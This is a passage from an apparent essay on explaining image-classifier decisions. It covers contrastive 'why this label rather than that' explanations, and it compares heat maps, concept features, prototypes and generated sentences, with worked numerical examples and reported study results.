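| Feature | Adds to "wolf" | Adds to "husky" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Snow | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Ears | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

The true answer to "why 'wolf'?" is mainly the fur, which contributes 4.0 of the 7.0 points in the "wolf" score. But fur adds the same amount to the "husky" score, so it doesn't explain why the label is "wolf" rather than "husky". The snow explains that, because it gives "wolf" a 2.0-point lead, which the ears reduce to 1.5.

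Removing the features one at a time confirms this. Without the fur, both scores are much lower, at 3.0 for "wolf" and 1.5 for "husky", but "wolf" still leads by 1.5 and has a probability of 82%. Without the snow, the scores are 4.5 and 5.0, so the label changes to "husky" and the probability of "wolf" falls to 38%.

A biologist who hears only that the fur counted most will probably conclude that the classifier is responding to the animal. She then trusts the label for a bad reason, even though what she heard is true.

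A different foil can make the fur important again. Suppose the classifier also has the label "polar bear", and for this photograph fur adds 2.0 to its score, snow 3.0 and ears nothing. "Wolf" then beats "polar bear" by 7.0 to 5.0. Fur adds 2.0 points to that lead and ears add 0.5, while snow subtracts 0.5. So the fur explains why the label is "wolf" rather than "polar bear", even though the snow explains why it isn't "husky".

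In a real deep network, the effect of snow may depend on the fur beside it, so there may be no single correct way to divide a score among features. But the arithmetic still shows that even a perfect division of the "wolf" score wouldn't answer the biologist's question without a similar division of the "husky" score.

### Which true cause gets mentioned

Even after a foil is chosen, there are often too many true causes to list. A real photograph might contain hundreds of details that favour "wolf" over "husky". In the research Miller surveyed, people rarely expect a complete cause. They select one or two causes from a very large number and treat those as the explanation.

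When people explain an event, they tend to select its unusual causes. The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré discuss fires in *Causation in the Law* (1959). No building burns without oxygen, but people who ask why a warehouse burned down want to hear about the dropped cigarette, because oxygen is also present in warehouses that don't burn. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, the oxygen becomes the natural cause to mention.

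An event can also stand out by breaking a rule. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this in 2008 with a story about a receptionist's pens. Only administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors often take them too. One day an assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more readily that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

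This preference makes sense if the asker's unstated foil is the normal course of events. The cigarette distinguishes this warehouse from an ordinary one, since both contain oxygen. An unusual cause is often also useful to know about. For example, a warehouse owner can ban smoking but not oxygen.

For the biologist, the unusual cause is the snow. She expects an animal classifier to respond to fur and muzzles, and she doesn't use the weather to identify a species herself. Suppose that in another photograph the muzzle and the snow each put "wolf" ahead by 1.0. Their effects are equal, but the snow is the one she needs to hear about.

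A program that selected causes automatically would need a measure of what is unusual, and the training images could supply the wrong one. Snow behind a wolf is normal in the husky and wolf classifier's training images, so the program might leave it out of the explanation. The measure has to be based on what the asker expects, which the classifier's data don't contain.

Selection also lets the explainer mislead without saying anything false. If an applicant's short employment and their postcode both lowered the score, a bank could mention only the employment. Miller points out that explainers and listeners may have different goals. He even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to make people trust a system. That would suit the bank, but the applicant wanted to know what had happened.

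### Why the listener matters

Miller's survey, which draws on more than 250 publications, also finds that explanations are social. One person transfers knowledge to another, usually in a conversation, and fits it to what the other already believes. A radiologist who tells a colleague about "a spiculated margin" would tell the patient that the edge of the spot looks ragged. If the colleague has already noticed the margin, the radiologist will mention something else.

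A conversation also lets the user change the question. Miller imagines a user who asks the program for small creatures why a picture is labelled "spider" and not "beetle", and learns that the creature has eight legs. The user then asks how the program knows there are eight, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why the answer isn't "octopus". No single heat map could answer all three follow-up questions. The first is about what the program detected in the picture, and a copy with the legs highlighted would answer it. The second is about the training data, in which nearly everything with eight legs had the label "spider". The third is about the list of labels, which doesn't include "octopus".

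Miller adds that probabilities are less effective in explanations than causes. People find a statistical generalization unsatisfying as a reason unless they are also told what causes it.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later turned this into a working method in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. They propose that designers first collect users' questions and then choose the explanation technique to match, and they try this on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

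### Explaining the difference between two scores

The usual heat map explains one label's score, so two labels competing for the same object produce nearly identical heat maps. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) gave an early demonstration using a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The standard method tested there marked both animals for "zebra" and for "African elephant". The paper's contrastive version marked only the zebra for "zebra".

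Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give a general recipe. It uses back-propagation, the calculation by which training works out how each weight affects the error. On a finished classifier, the same calculation can estimate how much each pixel, or each feature that a late layer detects, contributes to a label's score. Wang and Wang compute this for all the labels and subtract. If $c_i^k$ is the contribution of feature *i* to label *k*, and $s_k$ is that label's score, the contrastive contribution of feature *i* to label *t* is

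$$d_i = c_i^t - \sum_{k \neq t} \alpha_k c_i^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_j}}$$

The weights α are the probabilities softmax would give the rival labels if *t* were not on the list, so rivals with higher scores count more. With only two labels, the single rival has a weight of 1 and the formula gives the "Difference" column in the table above. With "polar bear" added, "husky" gets a weight of 0.62 and "polar bear" 0.38, so snow contributes 1.06 to "wolf", fur 0.76 and ears −0.12. These contributions answer the question "why 'wolf' and none of the others?"

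Two simpler methods already existed. One subtracts the average over all other labels, which changes almost nothing when there are 199 of them and most are irrelevant. The other subtracts only the strongest competing label, so it ignores the third-placed label.

Wang and Wang's argument for subtracting begins with a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. If fur added 10 more points to every label in the example above, the scores for "wolf" and "husky" would become 17.0 and 15.5, but the label and the 82% would stay the same. Fur would now account for 14 of the 17 points in an explanation of the "wolf" score alone, while the contrastive contributions would not change. Wang and Wang also prove that, for many methods based on back-propagation, the weighted subtraction gives the same map, up to a constant factor, as explaining the label's probability instead of its score, so a developer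 can get this map from existing software with one calculation per image.

Wang and Wang illustrate the effect with a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a classifier had labelled "northern fulmar", with a probability of 73% for the fulmar and 22% for the albatross. Ordinary heat maps from GradCAM, a widely used method, highlighted the bird for both labels. They then blurred the parts of the image that the "albatross" map marked as evidence against that label, which should make the label more probable. Its probability fell to 1% when they used the ordinary map to choose what to blur, but rose to 84% when they used the contrastive map.

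In their main test, Wang and Wang repeated this kind of editing on five collections of pictures with closely related labels: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. For each picture, they kept only the regions that a map marked in favour of the second-placed label and blurred the rest. Before the editing, that label's average share, counting only the top two labels, was between 28% and 31%. Editing with ordinary GradCAM maps raised it to between 41% and 67%, depending on the collection, and editing with contrastive maps raised it to between 78% and 89%.

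These results have held up fairly well. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the bird test with their own code and got 46% for ordinary GradCAM maps and 76% for contrastive ones. They also got the method to work on vision transformers, a newer kind of network. But they found a faulty equation and a wrongly reported setting in the original paper, and they couldn't reproduce its heat maps. In one of their examples, the contrastive map for the winning label marked a few spots in the background, which suggests that the classifier may have been using something other than the bird.

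The test measures the share of one label against its rival, and the contrastive method is designed to find exactly the pixels that affect that share, so the test favours this method by design. It is therefore good evidence that the maps answer the contrastive question, but it does not test whether people should always ask that question.

### Grouping the labels that compete

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) deals with pictures that contain several objects. In one example, the classifier gives a picture five likely labels: "cello" (84%), "acoustic guitar" (8%), "banjo" (4%), "violin" (2%) and "electric guitar" (1%). "Cello" and "violin" compete for the instrument on the right of the picture, and the other three compete for the one on the left. Contrasting each label with all the others by subtraction would mix up two questions: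 which object a label refers to, and why that object got this name and not a similar one.

The method first runs the classifier on the training images and groups labels that often appear together near the top of its predictions. A group may contain lookalikes, such as "hare" and "wood rabbit", or objects that often share a desk, such as "mouse" and "computer keyboard". For a new picture, the method makes one heat map for each group against the other groups, which locates the object. It then makes a map for each label against the others in its group. For "cello" against "violin", the second map marks the bottom of the instrument's body, which is large on a cello.

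Xie and colleagues tested whether the maps reflect what the classifier uses by deleting the marked pixels, most important first, from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. If a contrastive map is good, these deletions should make the chosen label's probability fall quickly while the probabilities of rival labels rise. On a measure that combines both changes, where lower is better, their maps scored between 17% and 25% lower than separate maps for each label, depending on the network and the basic heat-map method.

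They also tested the maps on 120 students, half of them postgraduates on a machine learning course and half first-year undergraduates with no experience of training such networks. Each student saw pictures with heat maps for two easily confused labels and had to match the maps to the labels. A student who guessed would be right about half the time.

| Share of correct matches | Separate map for each label | Earlier contrastive method | Xie and colleagues' method |
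|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| First-year undergraduates | 40% | 51% | 75% |

In the first column, students who saw ordinary heat maps did no better than chance, so they learned nothing from the maps about what separated the two labels. The higher figures should be read with more care, because a student can sometimes match a map without learning anything about the classifier. For the pair "ambulance" and "police van", the new method's map for "ambulance" marked a red cross, so anyone who knows what an ambulance looks like could match it.

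A contrastive heat map still shows only where the difference lies. If it marks the animal's head, the biologist has to guess whether the ears, the colour or the length of the muzzle mattered. More recent methods try to name the difference in terms of concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, used concepts to contrast any two labels, and tried their method on ImageNet classifiers and on a model that finds tumours in stained tissue. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) tested whether such explanations stay the same when someone rotates an image or adds noise, and found that their stability varied.

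### When nobody states the foil

All these methods need a foil, but people often just ask "why?" without naming one. Listeners are good at guessing the foil from tone and context, but a classifier's software receives neither. Xie and colleagues list the foils researchers have used instead: all other labels together, any other label, the label with the second-highest probability, a label the user picks, and a smaller model's answer.

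The second-placed label is a reasonable guess for the husky, but it can easily be wrong. For the Samoyed in the first section, the second-placed label was "papillon", and "white wolf" came far behind. Someone who asks "why 'Samoyed'?" because the animal looks like a wolf would get an explanation of how it differs from a papillon, a small dog with large ears. Wang and Wang's weighting wouldn't help much, since "papillon" would count about 200 times as much as "white wolf".

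The obvious way to find out which other label a user has in mind is to ask them. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can use the answer. According to *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), the method computes the contrast between the predicted label and one particular label that the classifier did not predict. According to Miller, a user who names this other label, the foil, also shows which part of the decision they don't understand.

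But the foil may not be one of the classifier's labels, a difficulty that Liao and colleagues also mention. The radiologist in the first table wants to know why the spot is a tumour rather than a cyst, and her classifier has only the labels "tumour" and "no tumour", so it has no score for "cyst" to subtract. The best available answer explains why the label is "tumour" rather than "no tumour", and she should know that this is a different comparison.

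Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish contrasts between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between two times. "Why did the bank refuse me when it approved my colleague on the same salary?" is a contrast between two objects. "Why is this scan labelled 'tumour' when last year's was labelled 'no tumour'?" is a contrast between two times. The methods above handle only the first kind, where the contrast is between two possible labels for one image. Explaining the change between the two scans would require comparing the images, which might differ because the hospital had bought a new scanner.

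### Questions that may have no foil

Many philosophers and psychologists hold that every why-question has a foil, even if it is unstated. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to learn how it fits with what else they know, and ask contrastive questions mostly when something unexpected happens. A developer who has just trained a classifier and wants to see what it responds to in a typical wolf photograph may have no alternative in mind, so "mainly fur, then snow" is a proper answer to her question.

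Defenders of the universal view can reply that the developer is asking why the label is "wolf" rather than anything else. Lipton considers this reading and finds that answering it amounts to giving all the causes. In practice, then, both sides would give her much the same answer, the full list of what raised the score. They disagree over whether "anything else" counts as a foil.

An explainer may guess wrongly whether a question is plain or contrastive. A developer who asks a plain question but gets a contrastive answer hears about the snow and not the fur, which is incomplete but still useful. The opposite mistake can mislead a biologist, who hears only about the fur and may count a husky as a wolf. An explanation can reduce this risk by including its foil, as in "compared with 'husky', the snow did most to raise the score for 'wolf'". If the biologist meant "coyote", she can then see the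 mismatch and ask again.

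## Forms of answer: heat maps, named features, similar cases and sentences

A biologist who asks "why 'wolf' rather than 'husky'?" could receive her photograph with the snow highlighted, a list of features, a few similar photographs from the training images, or a sentence. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* similarly divides medical explanations into feature-based, textual and example-based ones, with heat maps as a further type. Each form leaves something out, and a reader who doesn't notice what is missing will probably supply it from what she already knows about wolves.

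### LIME: masking patches and fitting a simple model

LIME, the method from *Why Should I Trust You?*, only needs to run the classifier and never reads its weights, so an auditor can apply it to a program that a company keeps secret. It relies on masking, which means covering part of an image with a neutral value. To explain the label "wolf", it goes through these steps:

1. Cut the photograph into patches. Standard software groups neighbouring pixels that look alike, so one patch might cover an ear and another a stretch of snow.
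2. Make many altered copies. For each copy, keep a random selection of patches and turn the rest grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy *z* a weight that shrinks the more it differs from the original *x*. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* measures the distance between two images and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
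5. Fit a simple model *g* that predicts the probabilities from the list *z*′ of visible patches. This model is a weighted sum with one number per patch, and the fit makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

6. Show the patches with positive numbers and grey out the others.

Here *f*(*z*) is the probability the classifier gave to the copy. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero number (ten, in the paper's image example), because nobody can take in hundreds.

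The husky photograph with scores of 7.0 for "wolf" and 5.5 for "husky" can serve as a small example. Suppose it has three patches, for fur, snow and ears, and masking a patch removes exactly what that feature adds to both scores. There are then eight possible copies. Fur adds the same to both scores, so masking it never changes the probability, and four results are enough:

| Visible, with or without the fur | Probability of "wolf" |
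|---|---|
| Snow and ears | 82% |
| Snow only | 88% |
| Ears only | 38% |
| Neither | 50% |

If all eight copies count equally and the sum may include a constant, the best fit is

probability of "wolf" ≈ 0.485 + 0.410 × snow − 0.093 × ears + 0 × fur

where each feature is 1 if visible and 0 if masked. LIME would therefore show the snow. For the complete photograph the formula gives about 80% instead of 82%, because a weighted sum can only approximate softmax.

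The fur gets zero because LIME explains the probability of "wolf" rather than its score. LIME's answer is therefore already contrastive, comparing "wolf" with all the other labels on the list.

In the paper's example, Google's Inception network gave a photograph the labels "electric guitar" (32%), "acoustic guitar" (24%) and "Labrador" (21%). The guitar was acoustic. LIME made a separate map for each label, and the one for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard. Both kinds of guitar have a fretboard, so the mistake is easy to understand.

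As the paper acknowledges, patches cannot explain every label. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no combination of visible and grey patches will reveal this, since the tone is in every patch. A weighted sum can also fit the classifier badly. If snow raised the "wolf" score only next to fur, no single weight for snow would be right. Users can measure how far the simple model's predictions are from the classifier's, and be suspicious of the map if the gap is large. In 2016, computing an explanation for one Inception label took about ten minutes.

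### Grad-CAM: reading a late layer

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is much quicker but needs access to the network's insides. A late layer of a typical image network produces a stack of small grids. Each grid belongs to one learned pattern and has high values in the cells where that pattern occurs. Grad-CAM estimates how much each pattern matters for a label *c* and adds up the grids accordingly:

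$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L_{ij}^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* is the value of grid *k* in row *i* and column *j*, *Z* is the number of cells in a grid, and *s<sub>c</sub>* is the label's score. The derivative is how fast the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly, and back-propagation computes it for every cell at once. Averaging the derivatives over the cells gives the pattern's weight. The heat map is *L*, and taking the maximum with zero removes every cell that counts against the label.

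Suppose one grid responds to snow-like texture and has a weight of 0.5 for "wolf", while another responds to pointed ears and has a weight of −0.2. A cell at the bottom of the photograph with a snow value of 4 and no ears scores 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and is coloured brightly. A cell at the top with an ear value of 3 and no snow scores −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which is set to 0, so it stays uncoloured.

The software then stretches the grid over the photograph. In many networks the grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so the bright area has soft edges and covers more than the region that affected the score. *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a classifier for chest X-rays, therefore describes its Grad-CAM maps as "coarse localization" and warns against reading them as outlines of a lesion. Because Grad-CAM explains a label's score, it could mark the fur in the husky photograph, which LIME would leave out.

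### Where, but not what

According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a heat map could help doctors see whether a classifier focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots. But the study described in that article found that the maps may not yet be good enough for this. Even a perfect map would highlight where in an image a network detects something without explaining what it detects there, which Herdt and Otero Baguer call a fundamental problem with these methods.

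Suppose the heat map for "tumour" marks a patch of the left lung. The classifier may have responded to the density of the tissue, the ragged edge of a spot, or the sharpness of the image there. A radiologist who sees a spot in the patch and naturally assumes that it affected the label has supplied part of the explanation herself.

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, doctors had no such knowledge to add. They looked at heat maps for a network that infers a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which doctors don't know how to do. They could not name any medically meaningful waveform that the network consistently reacted to. The maps also did not consistently highlight the part of the heartbeat that earlier research had linked to sex. The set-up may partly explain this, because the network processed ten seconds of the recording at a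 time and the highlights were spread over many heartbeats.

The gap is easier to miss when readers have relevant knowledge. Clinicians reviewed 100 maps for X-rays that *PulmoX-Net* had labelled correctly, and judged that 95% corresponded at least partly to the area of the expected abnormality. On average, they rated the maps' clinical plausibility 4.39 out of 5. These are good results for location, but a network that used the sharpness of the picture inside the right area would have received the same scores.

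Sometimes the location alone is enough to judge a network's reason. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* compared networks trained on whole chest X-rays with networks trained on images that showed only the lungs. The networks trained on whole images had better test results, but in two of them, the heat maps for "normal" and "lung opacity" hardly marked the lungs. A radiologist can reject that as evidence about the lungs without knowing which property outside them counted. Heat maps are therefore better at exposing a bad reason, such as a pen stroke or source tag, than at confirming a good one, because a map that marks the lung doesn't show which property of the lung counted.

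### Named features: concept bottlenecks

A concept is a feature that people have a word for, such as "ragged edge" or "long muzzle". In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores the image for each concept on a list and then computes the label from those scores alone. To train it, people have to label each training image and also mark which concepts are present.

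Suppose the lead of "wolf" over "husky" is 3.0 × (long muzzle) − 2.0 × (curled tail), and the concept scores for the husky photograph are 0.9 and 0.6. The lead is then 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5, which gives "wolf" a probability of 82%. The biologist can see that the label is "wolf" because of the muzzle score. If the muzzle looks short to her, she can replace 0.9 with 0.2, and the lead becomes −0.6, so the label changes to "husky". She could not correct a heat map in this way.

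An explanation in named features suits a radiologist, who already describes scans to colleagues in those terms. A refused credit applicant gets a similar explanation without a concept detector, because a credit model's inputs already have names.

A concept's name, though, only describes what the builders wanted the number to measure. The part of the network that scores "long muzzle" is itself an image classifier trained on examples, so it can learn its own shortcuts. If most long muzzles in the training images belonged to wolves in snow, snow may raise a short-nosed husky's muzzle score to 0.9. The biologist then sees "long muzzle" given as the reason for the label, when the real reason is still the snow.

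Even when a concept's name is right, its score can carry other information, because the score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Training that rewards only correct labels and roughly correct concepts could produce a score of 0.7 for a long muzzle on grass and 0.95 for a long muzzle on snow. A reader would take both as "yes", but the difference changes the lead by 0.75. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the label would remove this difference, but would probably reduce accuracy.

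The list itself is a further limit. If nobody put "snow" on it, no explanation from this model can contain the word.

### Finding concepts in a finished classifier

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, work on an existing classifier, whereas concept bottlenecks require training a new one. Herdt and Otero Baguer give the standard example of testing how much stripes matter for the label "zebra". The tester collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, feeds both sets to the network, and records the outputs of one layer. She then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of outputs. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, towards the stripe outputs, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, she calculates whether moving the layer's output slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. If it would for 90%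 of the photographs, stripes generally count in favour of "zebra".

The result explains how the system decides in general but explains little about its decision on a single photograph. The tester also has to think of the concept first, and her example pictures may share features she did not intend. Nearly all pictures of snow are bright, so a vector built from them could not show whether the husky and wolf classifier responded to snow or to any light background.

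Herdt and Otero Baguer's program finds the patterns behind each label, so people don't have to guess them. It takes about 500 images that a network gave the label, keeps the parts of a late layer's output that raised the label's score, and breaks them down into four recurring patterns. It illustrates each pattern with small crops from other images. To check the result, the researchers joined one crop per pattern into a single picture, using only crops that the network had not given that label. The network gave the joined picture the label in 911 of 1,000 cases, one for each label tested.

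In one of these explanations, for the label "basketball", the crops included a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall. When just those two crops were joined, the classifier answered "basketball" with 87% confidence, even without a ball.

Their program also compared the Siberian husky with the Alaskan malamute, a similar sled dog. When the program explained each label separately, it produced mostly dog faces that a person could hardly tell apart. When it searched for patterns that favour "malamute" over "husky", three of the four it found showed grass. The researchers then pasted a patch of grass into 128 images that the network had labelled "husky". The average probability of "husky" fell from 16.5% to 11.7%, and that of "malamute" rose from 8.0% to 10.0%. A black patch in the same place lowered both probabilities slightly. The grass therefore had a real but modest effect,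 and it cannot be the main thing this network uses to tell the two breeds apart.

The program supplies crops, and a person has to name them. The two researchers admit that a crop of a dog's head may stand for the whole head, or only for the nose or the eyes. The crops therefore narrow down what counted towards the label but don't fully identify it.

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) tried to link named features to their locations in an image by drawing them. Their system predicts concepts, such as a raised inner brow or a dropped jaw for the label "surprised", uses Grad-CAM to find where each one appears, and draws a few strokes over the important lines of the photograph. They report that people interpreted these sketches of facial expressions faster than heat maps. But the system adjusts the strokes until the sketch resembles both the photograph and the predicted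 label, so a sketch of the mislabelled husky would be pushed towards looking like a wolf, whatever had produced the label. Zhang and colleagues describe the drawing as a rationalization that goes beyond the original classifier.

### Similar cases

People often justify a judgement by pointing to a precedent. A radiologist may say that a spot looks like one she saw last year, which turned out to be malignant. A program can do something similar by finding the training images whose late-layer outputs are closest to the new image's.

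Prototype networks make the comparison part of the decision. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) traces them to ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 with the slogan "this looks like that". During training, the network learns prototypes, each of which corresponds to a patch of a training image. In a new photograph, it finds the patch most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up. Suppose "wolf" has two prototypes, each with a weight of 4. One is the grey flank of a training wolf, with a similarity of 0.8, and the other is a pair of legs in snow, with a similarity of 0.95. The score for "wolf" is then 3.2 + 3.8 = 7.0, and the biologist can see both prototypes and the patches that matched them.

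Matching parts of an image to similar patches from training images answers "why this label?" with evidence a person can inspect. It also shows some of the training images, which heat maps don't. But it doesn't show in what respect the patches are alike. If two patches both show legs in snow, they may match because of the legs or because of the snow. Heat maps have a similar ambiguity.

A person might see no likeness between two patches that the network treats as similar. Training shapes the late layers to predict labels, so two patches can end up close together because they are equally good evidence for the same label, however different they look. Herdt and Otero Baguer ran a small related test, using patterns they had extracted rather than a prototype network. They asked four colleagues to pick the odd one out from sets of five crops, four from one pattern and one from another. The colleagues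 were right 77% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, so most of the network's groupings apparently made sense to them, but not all. The researchers' colleagues may also have found the task easier than other people would.

Similar cases also raise a privacy problem. A hospital can't casually show one patient's scan to another, and a bank can't explain a refusal by showing the applicant the files of three people who failed to repay their loans. Many researchers have extended prototype networks since 2019, and the EPIC method now extracts prototypes from an already trained classifier without retraining it. But according to Borycki and colleagues, all these methods need access to a collection of real images.

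Their own method, ProDG, has an image generator make the prototypes instead. It first rearranges the outputs of the classifier's late layer so that each channel, as far as possible, responds to one visual feature. The rearrangement is reversible, and undoing it in the last step leaves all the label scores unchanged. Then it adjusts the generator's instructions to maximise what the researchers call purity, the share of one channel in the total response at the place where it responds most strongly:

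$$\text{purity} = \frac{Z_{c,h,w}}{\lVert Z_{:,h,w} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the response of channel *c* at position (*h*, *w*), and the denominator is the length of the vector of all channels' responses there. A purity of 1 means only this feature responds at that position.

This could be valuable for a hospital, since no patient's scan appears in the answer. It would be less useful to the developer of the husky classifier. Her problem is that all the wolves in the training folder stand on snow, and generated pictures can show what a channel responds to but not what was in that folder. The generator also starts from the names of the labels, and the procedure penalises instructions that differ too much from them, so its pictures may look more like textbook examples than the classifier's behaviour justifies.

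### Sentences

A sentence is the only one of these forms that the patient could read without help. In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues published an early system for writing such sentences. They trained it to produce descriptions that fit the picture and name features typical of the label. For a correctly labelled wolf, the result might be "this is a wolf because it has a long muzzle and a thick grey coat".

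But the training sentences are people's descriptions of animals, and people describing a wolf mention its muzzle. A system trained on them would have no basis for mentioning snow, even if the classifier detected only snow.

Vision-language models need no special training to explain a label in words, because anyone can ask them for a reason. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (May 2026), Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout give reasons, and whether asking for one affects the label. In each trial, a model saw one or five example images for each of two, three or four labels, and then had to label a new image. The images came from four public collections, of everyday objects, textures, flowers, and breeds of cats and dogs. There were 2,080 runs.

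The researchers had the model give the label either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation: a short one in ordinary language, the smallest set of visible features that would support the label, a set of IF–THEN rules for all the labels, or axioms in description logic. Description logic is a formal notation for definitions that lets a program check whether a conclusion follows. The prompt put the explanation before the label, so the model wrote its reasons before choosing.

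| What the model wrote | Correct labels, all four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary explanation | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| List of features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| IF–THEN rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Logical axioms | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls steadily as the explanations become more formal, and the column for all four models shows this. But most of the fall comes from one small model that did badly with logical axioms. The other three together lost less than one percentage point between the first row and the last, and LLaMA 4 Scout gained slightly. Ordinary explanations barely reduced accuracy. The title's claim that explaining is harder than predicting therefore has good support for formal logic in a small model, but almost none for the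 kind of reply the biologist would ask for. Stronger models existed by then, and they may handle the notation better.

The researchers had another model, a medium-sized version of GPT-5, rate the explanations on nine qualities from 1 to 5. For each rating, the model received the new image, the possible labels and the reply. Three of the researchers scored 192 of the trials by hand, and their scores agreed reasonably well with the model's on six of the nine qualities (a rank correlation above 0.60).

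Ordinary explanations scored 4.84 for logical coherence and 4.46 for freedom from invented details, but only 3.69 for naming features that separate the chosen label from the alternatives. Rules scored highest on that last quality, at 3.91, perhaps because the model had to write a rule for every label and so had to compare them. Axioms, which looked like proper logic but often contained little about the image, scored 3.10 on the same quality and 2.97 for coherence.

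The score for distinguishing features also fell from 3.86 with two possible labels to 3.40 with four. This drop fits what philosophers say about contrastive questions, since every extra label is another foil to rule out. This score was also the most consistently linked to correct labels across the four kinds of explanation, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 for all but the axioms. Replies that named a real difference were more often right, but the link is far too weak for a reader to judge a single label by it. In early trials, a model sometimes named the right flower but gave the wrong number of petals.

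None of the nine scores measures whether the features in the reply influenced the label, because the rating model only compared the text with the image. An accurate remark about the muzzle would score well on most of the scales even if the label had depended on the snow. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the reasoning language models write out can differ from the computation behind their answers. A sentence can answer any of the biologist's questions, including "was it right to decide so?", so it is hard to tell which one a given sentence answers.

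### Four answers about one husky

Suppose the biologist's classifier labels animals "wolf" whenever there is snow at the bottom of the picture, and she asks for an explanation in each form.

| Form | What she might receive | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Her photograph, greyed out except for the ground below the dog | Whether the snow itself, its brightness or something else about the ground counted |
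| Named features | "Snow", if it is on the list of concepts; otherwise perhaps "long muzzle: 0.9" | Whether the number for "long muzzle" measures the muzzle |
| Similar cases | Three training photographs of wolves, all standing in snow | Whether the match lies in the animals or in the ground |
| Sentence | "The animal has a long muzzle and a thick grey coat, like a wolf" | Whether the muzzle and the coat affected the label at all |

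The heat map and the similar photographs would show her the snow. The list of features would show it only if its builders had thought to include snow, and the sentence only if the generated text happened to include it. She would probably count the husky as a wolf if she had only the sentence, which is the easiest of the four to read.

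## Which parts of an image were enough for the label, and which were needed

The biologist's heat map marks the ground below the dog. She can't tell from it whether the ground alone would have produced the label "wolf", or whether the label would have changed without the ground. These are different questions, because a part of an image can be enough for a label without being needed for it. Chockler and Halpern use a definition of explanation that covers both. It comes from the theory of actual causality, which studies what it means for one particular event to cause another. Halpern published the general definition in 2016, and it applies to elections and forest fires as well as photographs.

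### The definition, clause by clause

The definition treats the classifier as a causal model *M*. Every pixel is a variable with a value, and the label *O* is a further variable that depends on the pixels. A context *u* is whatever sets the pixel values from outside, so for a classifier each context amounts to one image. Let *X* be a group of pixels, *x* the values they have in the image in question, and *o* the image's label. The notation [*X* ← *x*] means that someone gives those pixels those values, whatever they were before, and ⊨ means "makes it true that". Relative to a set *K* of images, the pixels *X* = *x* explain the label *o* if four conditions hold:

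1. Sufficiency. Copying the pixels into any image in *K* produces the label: $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x](O = o)$ for every $u$ in $K$.
2. Necessity. In every image in *K* that already has these pixels and this label, at least one pixel of *X* belongs to an actual cause of the label. For images, an actual cause is a smallest group of pixels that would have led to a different label if their values had been different. The group may include pixels outside *X*. In symbols, there is a pixel *V* in *X* and a possibly empty group *Y* of other pixels such that $(M,u) \models [V \leftarrow v', Y \leftarrow y'](O \neq o)$ for some new values $v'$ and $y'$, and no smaller group would do.
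3. Minimality. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.
4. Possibility. At least one image in *K* has both these pixels and this label.

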